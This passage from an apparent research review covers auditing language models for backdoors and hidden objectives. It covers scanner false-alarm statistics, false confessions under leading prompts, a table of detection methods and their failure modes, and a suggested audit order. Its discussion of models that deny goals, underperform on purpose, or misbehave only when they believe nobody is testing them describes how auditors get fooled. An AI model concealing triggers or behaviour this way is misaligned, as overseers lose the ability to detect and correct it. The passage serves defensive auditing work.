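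If 1% of models have a backdoor, which is only a guess, then among 10,000 models the scanner would flag about 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and, at the upper limit of its false alarm rate, about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flagged model would then have a 4% chance of containing a backdoor. A perfect detection rate would raise that only to 4.7%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the clean models. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

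Smaller tests leave more uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Khilar reports that adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight changes cut false alarms from two in six clean models to none. With only six clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

When a scanner returns a possible trigger, the auditor can check it using the test above. Suppose that 95% of real triggers pass the test and only 1% of strings from false alarms do.

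| Scanner's false alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance after the string also passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 99% |
| 5% | 15% | 94% |
| 20.6% | 4% | 80% |

The 95% figure is realistic for fixed payloads. All 36 strings that exposed a backdoor set off the payload at least 95% of the time, while the best strings from the five missed models never did. For insecure code, the strings that exposed a backdoor worked 45% to 90% of the time, so the auditor would need more prompts.

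The 1% is harder to justify, and it depends on the clean control. The scanner flags a model because some string changed its replies. If the string would change any model's replies, it will do so again on fresh prompts, so repeating the measurement won't expose the false alarm. If 90% of false alarms survived a repeat, a second flag would raise the chance of a backdoor only from 4.1% to 4.4%. The control catches these strings because they change its replies too.

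### When a scan finds nothing

If the scanner flags nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.15%, assuming that any backdoor would be of the kind the scanner was tested on. If half of all backdoors are of other kinds, and the scanner flags these no more often than it flags clean models, the chance falls only to 0.6%. It falls to 0.9% if nine in ten are of other kinds, and stays at 1% if all of them are.

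Repeating a scan with the same method doesn't help, because it misses the same kinds of trigger. An auditor who reports finding nothing should list the kinds of trigger and payload that the methods have detected in known cases. Readers can use a specific finding, such as "no fixed string that triggers a fixed reply", but the scan doesn't support the much broader conclusion that the model has no backdoor.

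### What a self-report is worth

An introspection adapter gives much weaker evidence than a working trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that underperform on purpose, and 33.0% of their answers described underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't underperform on purpose. One such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises a 1% chance of deliberate underperformance to 2%, or a 10% chance to 19%.

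Multiplying this ratio over many answers would be wrong because the answers all come from the same model and adapter, so they are not independent. Ten answers would give a misleading ratio of nearly 1,600. It is safer to compute one rate for each model and compare the suspect's rate with those of clean models. If the suspect were also clean, it would have a one in 20 chance of ranking above 19 comparable clean models by luck.

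The comparison also has to use the same adapter. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless roles in the adapter's training, its average rate of reporting harmful behaviours in a group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The adapter often reported behaviours from its training set when attached to the original model, with no hidden behaviour added.

### How a question produces a confession

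Models with no adapter also produce false confessions, especially when the question assumes there is something to confess. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) put 50 auditing questions to Llama 3.3 70B, as released, under three system prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the answers and had to describe the hidden behaviour or report that there was none.

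| System prompt | Auditor correctly found no hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gives the model a name and says nothing about goals | 53% |
| Says it has a secret goal and asks it to be open about it | 49% |
| Says it has a specific goal and must never deny it | 8% |

The third prompt rules out the true answer, "I have no special goal". A language model has to give some reply, so it will tend to name whatever goal best fits the prompt. Llama usually said that it wanted to maximise user engagement. The question can also supply the details of the answer. A harmless model, told that it was in a simulation where honesty had no consequences, said it was pursuing self-replication and accumulating data.

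The auditor was still wrong nearly half the time under the neutral prompt, partly because its instructions required it to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence was weak. An auditor, human or machine, needs to be allowed to conclude that there is nothing to find, just as the model is allowed to say so.

Such answers may draw on what people write about AI systems generally. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. Direct self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour, while answers about AI assistants in general had a correlation of 0.16. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, so a model that readily invents a sinister goal may still fail to report a real one.

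Contradictions are a useful warning that a model's answers may be false. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version of Llama that had a real hidden objective. It denied having a secret objective, then agreed that it had one, to take over the world. Both answers were false, because its real objective was a different one.

An auditor can also check whether a model keeps naming the same specific behaviour when the auditor rewords the question. Prasanna and colleagues told their auditor to do this because invented goals tend to be vague and to change between answers. Specific confessions were much rarer in a harmless model. Under the prompt that forbids denial, at most 1.5% of its answers matched any one of 12 hidden behaviours from AuditBench. The other two behaviours, promoting itself and making users emotionally attached, each matched 16.5% of answers because they resemble the engagement goal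 that models often invent. A confession to either is therefore weaker evidence, even if the model repeats it.

This harmless model was a control for a new way of getting confessions. The researchers trained ordinary copies of Llama to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday requests. At their best point in training, the copies confessed in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the AuditBench models under the same prompt. But the copies were better at revealing the topic of a behaviour than its details. When the auditor read 50 answers, it described the exact behaviour in 49% of cases for the copies and 62% for the AuditBench models.

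An auditor who trains a model to be more forthcoming needs the same kind of control. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them, which also made the models more likely to confess hidden objectives. To interpret such a confession, the auditor has to give a clean model the same training and count how often that model confesses.

### The methods compared

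| Method | Access | What the auditor must have or know | What it returns | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Outputs | Nothing | Existence, sometimes the behaviour | False confessions and trained denials |
| Recognition test | Outputs, preferably with probabilities | A candidate trigger | Whether the model singles out the candidate | A backdoored model may not recognise its trigger |
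| Payload test | Outputs | A candidate trigger and the payload | Whether the candidate is a trigger | Cannot suggest candidates |
| Token sweep (Hughes and colleagues) | Outputs, in very large numbers | The payload | A trigger, if it is on the list | Jailbreaks, and triggers longer than one token |
| Leak scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | The type of payload | A trigger or part of one | Triggers that vary or that the model seldom leaks |
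| Rewarded guesses (Shen and colleagues) | Weights | The payload and the poisoned data | A trigger | Nobody has reported results on clean models |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Weights | The original model and hundreds of fine-tunes | The behaviour | Invents behaviours from its training |
| Recognition from activations (Dingeto) | Weights | Questions with known options | A concealed answer, not a trigger | Models trained to obscure the signal |
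| Activation-matched copy (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights | A clean model to start from | Topics close to the trigger | Arbitrary strings |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | Weights | The original model and about five clean fine-tunes | One token of the trigger | Untested on large models, and attackers can evade it |

Dingeto's method can identify an answer without the version of the model from before the suspected change, but it needs that version to flag concealment on new questions.

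### An order of work

Testing a candidate gives the strongest evidence for the least effort, so the other methods are mainly useful for producing candidates. Most searches for a trigger require knowing the payload, so it makes sense to look for the payload first.

An auditor who can see only the model's outputs should begin with ordinary conversation and a wide range of tasks, which is enough to expose some behaviours. The auditor should then change the format, using text completion, prefilled replies and user turns written by the model, with a helper model supplying varied prompts. After that, the auditor should ask direct questions, worded neutrally and in many versions, and ask the clean control the same ones. Any word, topic or type of user that keeps turning up becomes a candidate for the payload test. If a candidate is a situation too expensive or dangerous to recreate, the auditor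 can use it in a recognition test instead.

Running different tools separately and pooling the leads helps. In *AuditBench*, some investigating agents could read reports from Petri, a program that holds many test conversations with a model. They identified that a model deferred to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted with the model. But they identified that a model withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. Agents that read the reports asked the model about a third as many questions, and many used those questions to follow up on possible problems described in the reports.

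An auditor with the weights can do all of this too, but should run the leak scanner early, because it needs no candidate trigger and returns a string to test. Reading the weights also takes little effort if the model is small and clean fine-tunes are available. If neither method finds anything, an introspection adapter may suggest a payload, and an activation-matched copy may suggest a topic. The auditor can then sweep the vocabulary for single tokens that produce the suspected payload, or try varied prompts about the suspected topic.

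General tools for interpreting activations can come later. In *AuditBench*, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained more strongly not to confess. But few AuditBench behaviours depend on a fixed string, so these results are a poor guide to how well methods designed for such strings work.

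Combining evidence from outputs and activations can help distinguish answers a model is hiding from answers it does not know. When Dingeto tested this on a password-locked model, activations alone gave an AUROC of 0.89, clues in the outputs gave 0.85, and the two together gave 0.93.

### From test models to real ones

The detection rates in these calculations all come from models that researchers built, and the rates can change sharply depending on how they built them. The tools in *AuditBench* had an average success rate of 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An introspection adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described 64.4% of behaviours from the categories in its training, but about 10% of those in AuditBench. Published detectors also tend to do worse on other people's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues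 tried ICLScan, a detector that tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in the prompt. Even when they gave it the exact payload, it found only a third of their backdoored Phi-4-mini models and none of their small Qwen ones.

Hidden behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect in test models. *AuditBench* warns that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerged from ordinary training might be spread more widely. Dingeto's results are consistent with this. The method identified 85% of the answers hidden by a model that answers wrongly unless it sees a trigger, but 63% of those hidden by a model that had learned to imitate a weaker one.

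The type of trigger also matters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that several methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. Methods that read activations did worse on a trigger that depended on context, although the paper's own method did well on both.

These difficulties are greater when the trigger is the model's sense of its situation, a kind of trigger that ToxScreen leaves out. If a model misbehaves only when it concludes that nobody is testing it, there may be no repeated string for a scanner to find. An auditor who guesses the trigger still cannot simply insert it, because the model has to believe that it is in real use. Suppose the model believes this on 2% of 200 test prompts and then produces the payload 90% of the time. The auditor would see about four payloads, fewer than the six that a 3% error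 rate would produce by accident.

Self-reports might, in principle, work better for scheming models. Prasanna and colleagues argue that a model pursuing a hidden goal across many situations has to know about the goal to watch for opportunities, whereas a backdoored model may know nothing about its trigger. For this reason they used only AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents. When they tried to pass a sleeper agent's backdoor to a copy through everyday answers, the copy did not acquire it. Their confession rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary backdoors. They are not direct evidence about scheming models either, since a model capable of such planning might also be much better at hiding what it knows.

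When nobody planted the backdoor, the auditor also has no clean control. There are no doctored examples to leave out of training, and the habit may come from thousands of ordinary examples or already be present in the original model. The auditor can still compare responses to similar prompts, as CrowdStrike did when it changed the customer described in a coding request. But no one has a list of which released models have such habits and which don't, so no one can measure how many a method misses.
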